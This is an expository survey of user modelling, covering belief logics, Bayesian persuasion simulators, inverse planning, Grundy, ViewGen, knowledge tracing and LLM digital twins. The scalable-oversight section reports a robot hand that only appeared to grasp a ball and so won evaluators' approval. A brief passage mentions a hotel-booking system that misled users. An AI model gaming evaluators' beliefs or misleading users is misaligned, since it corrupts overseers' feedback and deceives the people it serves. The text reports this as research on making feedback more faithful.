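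Konolige assumed, for simplicity, that believers apply their rules wherever they can. Ana would then believe the conclusion of a thousand-step derivation as long as each step used a rule she has. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) instead treat the expansion of beliefs as a finite computation and leave the choice of mechanism open. They also work out conditions under which one reasoner can safely predict another's beliefs by simulating the other's reasoning with its own reasoning mechanism.

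A system seldom knows a real person's inference rules, though. Chalupsky and Shapiro (1996), in *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents*, suggest that it use its own rules instead. In their example, an artificial agent called Cassie teaches complexity theory to a student called Oscar. Cassie temporarily adopts the beliefs it has recorded for Oscar, reasons from them, and ascribes its conclusions to him. One "obvious" conclusion is that if the problem classes P and NP are equivalent, a hard problem called SAT has a fast algorithm. When Cassie marks Oscar's exam, it discovers that he doesn't believe this.

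Cassie may have been wrong about Oscar's starting beliefs, in which case it should revise its model of them. But the exam paper might show that he has every one of them and hasn't put them together, in which case there is nothing to revise. Chalupsky and Shapiro therefore treat simulated conclusions as defaults, which direct evidence can override without changing the beliefs they were derived from. (ViewGen, another early program, used a broader default, ascribing its own beliefs to other people unless it had evidence against doing so.) Chalupsky and Shapiro's policy seems right for a user model. If Ana accepts the new departure time and still tells a colleague to expect her at the old arrival time, the system should withdraw its guess about her arrival but keep the entry for 7:40.

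### Beliefs about beliefs

The operators also nest. `B_Ana B_assistant p` means that Ana believes the assistant believes p. The formula is true if the assistant believes p in every world compatible with what Ana believes, whether or not the assistant actually believes p. In each of those worlds, the assistant believes p if p holds in every world compatible with what the assistant believes there.

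Suppose an assistant messages Ana that the bus now leaves at 7:40, but she still sets off at 7:50 because she believes it leaves at 8:00. If she didn't read the message, she has no belief about what the assistant believes, and sending it again may help. If she read it and thought the assistant had the wrong timetable, she believes that the assistant believes the bus leaves at 7:40, and a second message will probably just annoy her. A user model without nested beliefs would represent both cases the same way, because her own belief about the bus is the same in both.

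Nesting also lets a system describe Ana in ways she can't coherently describe herself. The assistant can record that the bus leaves at 7:40 and that Ana believes it doesn't. Ana can't sensibly assert "the bus leaves at 7:40, but I don't believe it", which is called a Moore sentence after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Chalupsky and Shapiro's notation allows any depth of nesting, as in "John believes that Sally believes that Cassie believes something". Errors accumulate with each level, because the system has to guess at one person's guess about another's reasoning.

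### Networks of credences

None of these logics represents how confident Ana is. The obvious extension gives each possible world a probability and defines her credence in a claim as the total probability of the worlds where it is true. The problem of logical omniscience remains. If p implies q, then q is true in every world where p is true, so her credence in q can't be lower than her credence in p. Her credence in every logical truth must also be 1.

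The other difficulty is that ten claims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, too many to ask Ana about each one. A Bayesian network needs fewer probabilities because it has an arrow from one claim to another only where the first directly affects the second. Each claim then needs only a small table, which gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. If no claim has more than two arrows pointing to it, ten claims require at most 40 numbers.

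Ana's credence in the proposition "Social media are making people stupid" might depend on whether she believes that short videos reduce attention span. Suppose she would give the proposition a credence of 0.66 if she were sure that they do, and 0.34 if she were sure that they don't. If her credence that short videos reduce attention span is 0.5, her credence in the proposition is 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.50. If an article that doesn't mention stupidity raises her credence in the belief about short videos to 0.9, her credence in the proposition rises to 0.63.

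Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built such networks for 27 debate topics in order to simulate people in conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Some researchers estimate belief networks from survey answers, but here language models supplied nearly everything:

1. One model received the proposition and wrote four related beliefs that might explain why people accept or reject it. It also drew arrows between them, each with a sign to show whether the first belief makes the second more or less likely.
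2. A second model scored every combination of true and false for the four beliefs and the proposition, 32 in all, by how probable it was as a set of survey responses.
3. From these scores, the researchers calculated a probability table for each claim, given the claims that point to it.
4. They removed arrows whose effect was inconsistent or close to zero, corrected the signs of the others, dropped beliefs with no remaining path to the proposition and fitted the tables again. An average of 3.45 related beliefs per topic survived.

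During a conversation, a language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs each argument bears on, how relevant it is, and whether it supports or opposes them. The program turns these estimates into a multiplier, which for a supporting argument is 1 + *fu*, where *f* reflects the argument's relevance and its rhetorical force for this simulated person, and *u* runs from 0 (neutral) to 1 (full support). With *f* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.24. The program multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by 1.24, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. A credence of 0.50 in the related belief becomes 0.55, and in the example above, credence in the proposition rises from 0.50 to 0.52. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new credences.

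The second step is questionable because its prompt asks for the answers of "one randomly selected adult American". The resulting tables therefore contain a language model's estimates of which opinions tend to go together across a population, but the simulator uses them as the links between one person's beliefs. Two opinions may go together across a population because both are common among the young, even if neither has any bearing on the other for Ana. The network is tailored to the individual mainly through the starting credence and a simple setting for whether logic, emotion or authority moves the person most.

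### How well the network matched people

Moore and colleagues also recruited people to talk with OpenAI's GPT-5, which tried to change their minds. After each of its messages, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 0 to 100. In a group of 84 people who discussed the social media proposition, about half barely changed their ratings. The others tended to change theirs a lot early on and then move partway back.

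In the first comparison, a language model read conversations along with the changing belief reports and scored how human the persuaded party seemed, out of 100. Real people averaged 80.0 and the network 81.3, while a language model told to play the part scored 64.7. Describing the network in that model's prompt didn't help (64.2), so the gain seems to come from doing the updates. But seeming human to a language model is a weaker test than predicting what a human does.

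A second comparison came closer to that, using the 84 participants' ratings of each related belief before and after the conversation. Moore and colleagues started each simulator from a participant's own beliefs and compared the results with those of a real person who had started out similarly. On a scale from 0 to 1, they report an average error of 0.1429 for the network, 0.1450 for the language model with the network description and 0.1454 for the plain language model. The best and worst differ by only a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale, and the entire difference comes from a single proposition. The researchers reasonably call the result a pilot signal.

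Using one participant to predict another gave a larger error, 0.1507. That doesn't mean the simulators understood these people better than other people would. A single person's answers contain quirks that don't carry over to anyone else, so a simulator can beat that benchmark by staying near the typical response. (Statisticians exploit the same fact in partial pooling, which pulls estimates for individuals towards the group average.)

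The network's clearest advantage was that it resisted bad arguments. When a persuader only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", the network moved less than it did with GPT-5 as the persuader, by 0.069, while the plain language model moved more, by 0.076. Repetition alone raised one simulated person's credence that governments should have the right to censor the internet from 0.03 to 0.92. A record of credences with a fixed rule for changing them evidently prevents some absurd behaviour, but it hasn't yet been shown to track particular people much better.

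It also limits whom the system can represent, because everyone who discusses a topic gets the same few related beliefs. If Ana thinks social media make people stupid because her brother stopped reading novels, the network may not include her reason. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ in which beliefs matter to them.

### Inferring a belief from an action

Participants in a study can report their credences every few minutes, but commuters generally don't. A system often has to work backwards from behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe how this might work. They begin with a planner, a program that takes a goal and an environment and works out which actions would reach the goal at the lowest cost. People don't always choose the best action, so the planner gives better actions a higher probability instead of ruling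 the others out. Bayes' rule then runs the planner in reverse. Applied to beliefs, it is:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the belief was before the action. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had the belief. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for the competing beliefs must be rescaled to add up to 1.

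Suppose an assistant starts with a prior probability of 0.5 that Ana believes there is an 8:00 bus. It then learns that she walked to the stop at 7:55. She would do this with probability 0.8 if she believed there was an 8:00 bus, and 0.1 if she didn't. Multiplying each of these by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that she believes there is an 8:00 bus is therefore 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89.

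The prior matters a good deal. If nine in ten passengers have read the notice about the new timetable and the assistant knows nothing else about Ana, its prior should be 0.1. The same walk then raises it to 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47. Much of what looks like a judgement about Ana therefore comes from information about other passengers.

The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1 also assume that she wants to catch a bus. Suppose the assistant thinks she is just as likely to be meeting a friend at the stop at 8:00. If she is meeting a friend, she would walk there at 7:55 with probability 0.8, whatever she believed about the timetable.

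| Bus time Ana believes in | Her goal | Prior | Likelihood of the walk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | catch the bus | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 7:40 | catch the bus | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 8:00 | meet a friend | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 7:40 | meet a friend | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |

The products add up to 0.625, and those with the 8:00 belief account for 0.400 of it, so the probability of that belief is only 0.64. More importantly, the walk can't distinguish a mistaken Ana who wants the bus from a well-informed Ana who is meeting a friend. Both would take it with probability 0.8, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If Ana rarely meets a friend, the mistaken belief will be more probable after the walk, but only because it already was before.

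Seeing her take the same walk every morning would help only if the two explanations differed in how often they predicted it. The assistant needs to ask her or observe something the explanations predict differently, such as whether she looks up the road for a bus at 8:03. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem "ill-posed" for this reason and note that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what people tend to think and want.

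In their own experiments, participants watched animated agents move through simple mazes and judged where they were heading. The model assumed that the agents could see everything, so their beliefs always matched the maze and only the goal was unknown. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to settings that agents can see only in part, where their beliefs can be wrong. The extended model closely matched people's judgements in two experiments. This is good evidence about how people interpret one another, but not about whether their interpretations are correct. Inverse planning also shares any mistakes people make by assuming that others act sensibly.

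### Assuming too much rationality

Language models appear to make the same assumption. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024, first on predicting choices and then on interpreting them.

The first test used a dataset of 13,006 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, and the researchers analysed 9,831 of the problems. By a simple standard, the rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people actually chose. When it was asked to predict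 the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to the human ones.

In the second test, the models had to infer preferences. They ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking a single sweet over two others is better evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with a rational model's. When the items were electric shocks, its correlation with people's ranking was lower, at 0.87.

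GPT-4o was very good at interpreting people's choices as a human observer would, but much worse at predicting them. This should worry anyone who judges a user model by whether its inferences seem reasonable, because the evaluator may make the same mistake as the model. Newer models may do better, and gambles with stated odds differ greatly from everyday situations such as waiting at a bus stop, but the mistake would affect inferences about belief in a predictable way.

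Suppose Ana has read the new timetable but walks to the stop at 7:55 out of habit. A system that assumes she acts rationally will treat the walk as strong evidence that she still believes there is an 8:00 bus. If it allowed for habit, it might set the probability of the walk at 0.6 if she has the false belief and 0.3 if she doesn't, instead of 0.8 and 0.1. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that she has the false belief would then be 0.67 rather than 0.89. Assuming too much rationality leads a system to attribute false beliefs to people who were acting out of habit.

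### What an evaluator thinks the AI did

Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. People rate what a system does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. A rating, like other actions, depends on what the evaluator believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball while evaluators watched on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and the evaluators gave positive feedback, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

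Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour that the evaluator *believed* she saw. If she approved, thinking the hand had grasped the ball, then she values grasping, and training should encourage it. Without a model of her belief, her approval would look like a preference for hands hovering in front of balls. As with Ana and her friend, either a mistaken belief or an unusual goal could explain the same behaviour.

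In their formal version, the evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as "touched the ball" and "grasped the ball", and places some value on each:

- The true value of a behaviour is the sum, over all features, of how far the feature is present × how much she values it.
- Her feedback is the sum, over all features, of how far she *believes* the feature is present × how much she values it.

If the system knows what she believes about each video, it can use her feedback to solve for her values and then apply them to what really happened. Say she watches the misleading video, believes that the hand touched and grasped the ball, and gives it a score of 1. The values of touching and grasping must then add up to 1, but she might care only about grasping, only about touching, or a bit about both. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what her feedback leaves undetermined. Now she watches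 a second video in which the hand clearly touches the ball without grasping it, and gives it 0. So touching is worth 0 to her and grasping is worth 1. The hand in the first video actually did neither, so the true value of that video was 0, even though she gave it 1.

They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations are varied enough that adding and subtracting multiples of them can reproduce the true features of every possible behaviour. An evaluator who always believed that touching and grasping went together would never provide enough information, however many videos she rated.

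All of this assumes the system already knows which features she thinks in and what she believes about each video. Lang and Forré accept this is unrealistic. They show that a less exact model can be enough if its features translate into hers in a suitably simple way, and they suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

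They also point out that some belief model will always fit the feedback. For example, a model could use a single feature, "goodness", and assume that the evaluator scores each video by how much goodness she believes it contains. But specifying how much goodness each behaviour really contains would require already knowing her values. The method is therefore useful only where it is easier to find out what she believes than what she wants. That is plausible when she is watching a robot hand through a badly placed camera, but much less so when she is judging a long mathematical proof that she can't follow.

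## Early systems that kept an explicit model of each user

Kobsa's *Generic User Modeling Systems* traces the field to two lines of research from the late 1970s. Allen, Cohen and Perrault studied how a listener works out a speaker's goal, as an attendant at a railway information booth does, and Elaine Rich built a user-modeling program called Grundy. For about twenty years afterwards, most user models were made of entries that a person could read, so when a program guessed wrongly about someone, a programmer could usually find the rule responsible.

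### Grundy's stereotypes

Grundy, a system described in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979), asked each user a few questions and then suggested novels. The paper classifies user models by whether they describe a typical user or a particular one, whether the user supplies the information or the system infers it, and whether they cover lasting characteristics or passing ones such as a current goal. Grundy's models were individual, inferred and long-term. Rich preferred inference because people dislike long questionnaires and are often unreliable about themselves. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) points out that the problem is worse in tutoring, because a student can't report what he "knows incorrectly".

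Grundy used stereotypes to infer a lot from a short conversation. A stereotype was a bundle of traits that the program assumed of anyone who fitted a type until it had evidence to the contrary. Each trait had an attribute, a value and a rating. Values on the simple scales ran from −5 to 5. The rating, from 0 to 1000, measured how likely a person of that type was to have the trait. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype, for example, included (thrill, 5, 700) and (romance, −5, 500).

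A trigger was an event that activated a stereotype, and it also had a rating. If a user said he didn't watch television, a trigger with a rating of 800 activated NON-TV-PERSON, which predicted an educated and serious reader. Rich notes that he might just be unable to afford a television. Stereotypes could trigger other stereotypes, and each one also activated the more general types above it. The most general type, ANY-PERSON, had middling values with ratings so low that almost any other evidence would override them.

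Grundy combined the active stereotypes into a record of the individual user. Each entry in the record had a fourth part, a list of justifications. These are five of the entries for a user who had a female name and had described herself as a feminist and an intellectual:

| Attribute | Value | Rating | Justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | liberal | 910 | FEMINIST, INTELLECTUAL |
| Piety | −3 | 423 | WOMAN, FEMINIST, INTELLECTUAL |
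| Tolerance of violence | −5 | 597 | WOMAN |
| Romance | 3 | 696 | WOMAN |
| Nationality | USA | 100 | ANY-PERSON |

The FEMINIST stereotype alone gave liberal politics a rating of 700, but INTELLECTUAL also predicted liberal politics, which raised the rating to 910. The stereotypes made conflicting predictions about piety. For numerical traits like this one, Grundy averaged the predicted values, weighted by their ratings, and reduced its confidence in the result. If one stereotype predicts −5 with a rating of 800 and another predicts 3 with a rating of 400, the average is about −2.3.

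Grundy chose a book by picking one of the user's more marked traits at random, collecting books that suited that trait and selecting the best overall match. One user, John Greene, described himself in thirteen words, including "jewish". Grundy inferred from that word that he was politically liberal and interested in religion, and it suggested a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he turned the book down, the program went through its reasons for the choice, starting with the least certain, until he confirmed that he wasn't interested in the relationship of man to God. It could then change that entry and keep the rest of his record.

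Grundy also revised the stereotypes themselves, using a weighted average:

new value = (constant × old value + value suggested by this user) / (constant + 1)

With a constant of 9, a stereotype's prediction of 5 for suspense would drop to 4.6 after a user whose answers suggested 1. A large constant stops a few unusual users from distorting the stereotype. The program raised ratings when a prediction was confirmed and lowered them when it failed. It also adjusted the triggers' ratings, because a failed prediction could mean either that the stereotype was wrong or that the user had never belonged to the type.

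The MAN stereotype changed the most. It initially predicted a taste for fast plots and suspense, but the men who used Grundy were all university faculty and graduate students, who tended to prefer more philosophical books. By the end, the stereotype was a better description of male academics. This helped Grundy with the next professor, although the stereotype still described a group rather than an individual.

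### Grundy's results

Rich observed 23 people using Grundy. At the end of each conversation, the program also suggested some books at random, and users said whether each suggestion looked good. Of the suggestions based on the user model, 102 looked good and 39 looked bad, a success rate of 72 per cent. Of the random suggestions, 54 looked good and 60 looked bad, a success rate of 47 per cent.

That is decent evidence that the records made Grundy's suggestions more appealing. In 1983, Rich put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a billion, but a standard test on the published counts gives about one in 20,000, and even that treats several answers from one person as independent. The evidence is also limited because users judged short descriptions rather than books they had read. In the random condition, Grundy chose at random which features of a book to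 mention, so part of the improvement may have come from more appealing descriptions. Rich also added some words, stereotypes and triggers during the experiment, after conversations had suggested them.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment never compared Grundy with a program that recommended the same sort of book to everyone. Since Grundy's male users were all academics, a program that always suggested literary classics might have done nearly as well. The experiment shows that the user model was better than nothing, but not how much of Grundy's success depended on telling one user from another.

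The same problem affects the stereotypes' best-documented success. They predicted that ten of the users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth said he was definitely not interested, although he fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest (scientist, artist and contemplative). Agreement between stereotypes normally raised a rating, so the prediction about him had more support than predictions about users who fitted only one. Rich doesn't report how many of the other thirteen users were interested, so the stereotypes may have done no better than assuming that everyone was.

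Eight entries in the female user's record, not counting her gender, rest on the WOMAN stereotype alone. They include the lowest possible tolerance of violence and of suffering, though she had said nothing about either. Grundy excluded books that were more violent than a user's record allowed, so if she liked war novels, it might never offer her one, and she would have no chance to correct the mistake. Rich noted the general problem that early inferences had more influence than later ones because they shaped the questions and suggestions that followed.

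Kobsa (1993), in *User Modeling*, says that apart from Rich's study, hardly anyone in the 1980s checked whether user models were useful. He also cites a 1990 experiment in which Robert Allen asked people to predict which newspaper articles others would find interesting. Allen concluded that even people might be unable to do this.

### ViewGen: assume that others agree

Grundy mainly recorded users' tastes, while ViewGen, by Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks, dealt with beliefs. *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, by Lee and Wilks, explains that ViewGen ascribed its own beliefs to other people by default, but only when it needed to. For example, if its database included the fact that the world is round and John's view mattered, the program assumed that he agreed.

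*Your Metaphor or Mine* (Wilks, Barnden and Wang) describes how ViewGen stored beliefs in nested compartments, with a viewpoint for each person, divided by topic. Each person's viewpoint sat inside the system's own because it consisted of the system's beliefs about that person. It normally held only beliefs worth reporting, often ones that conflicted with the system's own, such as John's belief that the Earth is flat. To work out John's view of the Earth, the program copied its own beliefs on that topic into his viewpoint, except any that his stored beliefs contradicted. This saved a great deal of storage because the program didn't have to record the ordinary beliefs it assumed John shared.

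Wilks and colleagues list expert knowledge, knowledge about oneself and secrets as beliefs that shouldn't spread in this way. Someone who knows how many fillings she has would not normally assume that anyone else knows, except perhaps her dentist. ViewGen used stereotypes to handle expertise. It could store the fact that antibiotics treat bacterial infections in a stereotype for doctors, and ascribe that knowledge to John only if it believed he was a doctor.

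ViewGen also built beliefs about beliefs only when it needed them. Many theories of conversation relied on mutual belief, in which A and B both believe something, A believes that B believes it, B believes that A does, and so on in an infinite series that no program can store. In a study of recorded dialogues, Lee found no exchange that required more than two levels of nesting. According to Lee and Wilks, when speakers were wrong about which beliefs they shared, they quickly repaired the misunderstanding with corrections and repetitions.

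Lee's *Belief ascription in mixed initiative dialogue* gives an example from a version for medical conversations. A patient with abdominal pain says that he has a pain in his "stomach" and, later, that he was told such pain is never serious. His loose use of "stomach" is harmless, so the program can interpret the word as patients typically use it and continue. The belief that the pain is never serious is dangerous, so the program interrupts its diagnosis to correct him. Nested beliefs also let the system distinguish error from deception. When a speaker conveys something the system thinks is false, the system treats him as mistaken if it believes that he believes it, and as deceptive if it has evidence that he believes the opposite.

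The default rule is sensible for beliefs about the shape of the Earth but risky for anything the system has learned recently. Suppose a travel assistant loads the new timetable and has no record of what Ana thinks. By default, it will assume she believes the departure is at 7:40 and have no reason to mention it. Evidence against ascribing a belief was normally an explicit record that the person believed the contrary, so the rule works worst for people whose mistakes haven't come up yet. A designer could treat recent changes as another kind of atypical belief, but someone would have to identify them. Lee and Wilks argue for ViewGen from worked examples and dialogue transcripts, and they don't report how often its default was right about real speakers.

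### BGP-MS: a reusable user model

Grundy's user model was built into the program, so anyone who wanted one for another program essentially had to start again. In the 1980s, researchers began to build "shells", empty user modelling systems that other developers could fill with rules for their own subject. Tim Finin's GUMS (1986) was an early example. It could store facts about a user, check new ones for consistency and answer an application's queries, but no application ever used it.

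In 1993 Kobsa described his BGP-MS, a more ambitious system that kept a user's beliefs, goals and abilities in separate partitions. It allowed any depth of nesting and distinguished private assumptions from those that the user and the system shared. Developers could enter assumptions in a formal logic and define separate rules for activating and withdrawing stereotypes. The withdrawal rules matter because a person may stop fitting a stereotype, or may never have fitted it.

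BGP-MS also came with a library of inferences that applied to any subject. An application only had to report the type of exchange that had taken place. If it reported refusing a user's request, for example, BGP-MS could record that both sides now believed that the user wanted the thing and that the system didn't. A later version ran as a network server, so several programs could consult the same model of a user. If Ana entered in her calendar that she catches the 8:00 bus, her travel assistant could have used that information too.

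Shells made some practical problems easier to see. A program might assume that Ana is an expert and infer that she knows ten technical terms. If the first assumption turns out to be wrong, the program should also withdraw the other ten, except any that have independent support. UMT, a shell by Giorgio Brajnik and Carlo Tasso, did this by recording which assumptions depended on which. Judy Kay's um toolkit listed the evidence for and against each entry in a user's model. It treated the model as the user's property and let the user inspect and alter it, though Kay accepted that some users might sabotage their own models.

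Kobsa agreed that users should be able to inspect the models systems kept of them, partly because systems could use these models against users' interests. For example, the hotel-booking program HAM-ANS had a mode that misled users to influence their choice of room. But Kobsa doubted that people would get much from reading thousands of trivial assumptions written in modal logic.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

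Tutoring systems had a narrower task and much better data, because students answer question after question on the same material. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a tutor that taught programming languages and contained several hundred rules for writing short programs. Its model of the student was an overlay model, as Kass and Finin use the term, but it stored the probability that the student had learned each rule rather than a yes or no.

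The method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each rule as either learned or not learned and assumes that students never forget. It needs four numbers for each rule:

- the probability that the student already knows the rule before first using it;
- the learning rate, the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at any given opportunity;
- the slip probability, that a student who knows the rule makes an error;
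- the guess probability, that a student who doesn't know it gets the step right anyway.

Say the tutor puts the probability that Ana has learned a rule at 0.40, with a slip probability of 0.10, a guess probability of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. She answers correctly. The probability that she knew the rule and didn't slip is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The probability that she didn't know it and guessed is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she knew it:

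0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

She may also have learned the rule from the exercise. There is a 0.25 probability that she didn't already know it and, if she didn't, a 0.15 probability that she learned it, so the new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.08, and the chance of learning would then have raised it to 0.22. After a second correct answer the estimate passes 0.95, the level at which the tutor counted a rule as mastered.

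A correct answer raises the estimate only if the guess and slip probabilities add up to less than 1. Otherwise, students who don't know the rule would be at least as likely to answer correctly as those who do. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro warn in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* that the usual procedure for fitting the model's parameters to data can settle on degenerate values, so researchers restrict the allowed values. The two-state assumption is also a simplification. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues describe knowledge as gaining strength with practice and producing errors while it is weak.

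Corbett and Anderson tested the model on 25 students in a programming course. The accuracy it predicted for each step correlated at 0.71 with the students' actual accuracy across 203 steps in the required exercises. Because the comparison pooled the students, it shows that the model could distinguish hard steps from easy ones, but not that it could predict which student would fail at a given step.

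The final quiz was a better test of the individual estimates. The tutor gave each student between 1 and 49 extra exercises, stopping when its estimate for every rule reached 0.95. Students who needed more exercises did worse on the quiz, with a correlation of −0.44, though the number of exercises should not have mattered if everyone had mastered the rules. Those who needed more may have had weaker study habits, or more trouble with the quiz's different coding environment. But the tutor also used the same four numbers for every student, which would make it overestimate slow learners and underestimate fast ones. When the researchers fitted these numbers separately for the better and worse scorers, the average probability of knowing a rule at the start was 0.63 for the better group and 0.49 for the others.

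### Missing knowledge and wrong beliefs

A low probability of mastery doesn't show what the student believes instead. Suppose a student answers 25 to 52 − 37 and 43 to 83 − 46. A knowledge-tracing tutor would lower its estimate that he can subtract with borrowing. But both answers are what he would get by always taking the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. If that is his rule, he will answer 54 to 74 − 28 and get 68 − 25 right. Careless students make many different errors, so two that fit the same faulty rule are fairly strong evidence for it.

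Some tutoring systems included a bug library, a catalogue of common misconceptions that the program could compare with a student's answers. A match let the program predict particular wrong answers, which it could not do from a mastery score alone. TAGUS, a 1995 system by Ana Paiva and John Self, had a bug library in its diagnostic component and could also simulate a user by reasoning forward from the user model, according to Kobsa.

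A bug library is limited to mistakes that someone thought of in advance. It might contain "uses last year's timetable", which would fit Ana, but probably not "confuses the 8:00 with a bus her aunt used to take". The library lists what students in general tend to get wrong, and the system uses a student's own answers only to select from that list.

Students can also get high mastery scores by answering correctly while holding wrong beliefs. In Corbett and Anderson's course, students practised first on simple lists and later on lists that contained other lists. They could pass the early exercises with a rule that worked only for simple lists, and the tutor would then raise its estimate of the probability that they had learned the intended rule. Corbett and Anderson conceded that they could track how students handled symbols but not, directly, what the students understood.

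### What replaced these systems

Outside education, the elaborate logical models mostly disappeared in the second half of the 1990s. Kobsa says BGP-MS seems to have been the only academic shell used outside the institution that developed it, and there were few reports of extensive use. Online shops had little use for nested beliefs and wanted systems that could adapt during a newcomer's first short visit and cope with sudden increases in traffic.

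Many later systems turned to collaborative filtering, which compares a customer's purchases and ratings with other people's and recommends what the most similar customers chose. Grundy could have recommended novels this way without a stereotype of an intellectual, given enough readers who had liked the same novels. The method suits matters of taste, where it is hard to predict a person's choice by step-by-step reasoning. But such a system doesn't record why it expects someone to like a book, and Kobsa points out that explicit assumptions about users can serve purposes beyond the original one. For example, a travel assistant's record that Ana believes there is an 8:00 bus could also help her calendar and alarm clock, which would have little use for a list of similar customers.

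Commercial software continued to use stereotypes, assigning visitors to groups by age, gender and behaviour. Language models can now make similar guesses from a name or a short description without anyone writing the stereotype down. Commercial products also adopted the idea of a central user model that serves several applications. Kay's idea of a user model that people can inspect continues in the saved memories of today's chat assistants.

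Of these early methods, Bayesian knowledge tracing has lasted best. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* reports that it has been widely used in tutoring systems and is often the starting point for more complicated models. San Pedro and Baker, in *Knowledge Inference Models Used in Adaptive Learning*, discuss it alongside newer methods, including deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the four numbers of Bayesian knowledge tracing with a neural network, and Elo ratings, which come from chess. These methods still mainly estimate whether a student will get the next question right, so a tutoring system needs another way to find out what Ana wrongly believes.

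## Survey studies: predicting a particular person's answers

Survey researchers want to predict what a particular person will say about crime, marriage or the press. Unlike a tutor's questions, theirs usually have no right answer. Many researchers now use language models to make these predictions, which they can check against real people's answers.

### How to build and test a digital twin

To build a digital twin of Ana, researchers would typically go through these steps:

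1. Ask her a lot of questions in a survey or an interview, and set some of her answers aside as held-out items.
2. Put the rest of the material in a language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer as she would.
3. Give the model the held-out questions.
4. Compare its answers with hers.
5. Ask her the same questions again about two weeks later, to see how often she agrees with herself.

Ana's twin and her neighbour's twin are usually one model with two different prompts.

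The retest matters because people answer inconsistently. If Ana repeats 80 of her 100 answers and the twin matches 60 of the originals, its raw accuracy is 60 per cent and its normalised accuracy is 60/80, or 0.75. Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, because a twin can match Ana's answers more often than she repeats them. Suppose she says yes to some question nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a twin that always predicts yes will be right with probability 0.9. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the twin is perfect, and a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that it has captured nine tenths of what there is to know about her.

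### Two hours of interview

The best-known twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using a script other researchers wrote for a project on American life. The interviews began with the person's life story and later covered work, money, race and politics. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire, and took part in five economic games for real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and gave the same answer to 79.5 per cent of the GSS questions.

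The researchers dropped 27 GSS questions that more or less repeated questions from the interview, which left 150. They first built the twins with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in November 2026 they released a new version of the paper with twins built using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the share of GSS answers that each kind of twin matched, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
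|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| A short self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| The interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| The interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

(Papers that cite an earlier version give 0.74 rather than 0.71 for GPT-4o with demographic facts.)

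Giving the model more information about the person made its predictions more accurate. On 132 of the questions, always guessing the most common answer would have been right 57.2 per cent of the time. On the same questions, the Opus twins with demographic facts were right 58.6 per cent of the time, and those with interviews and survey answers 71.8 per cent.

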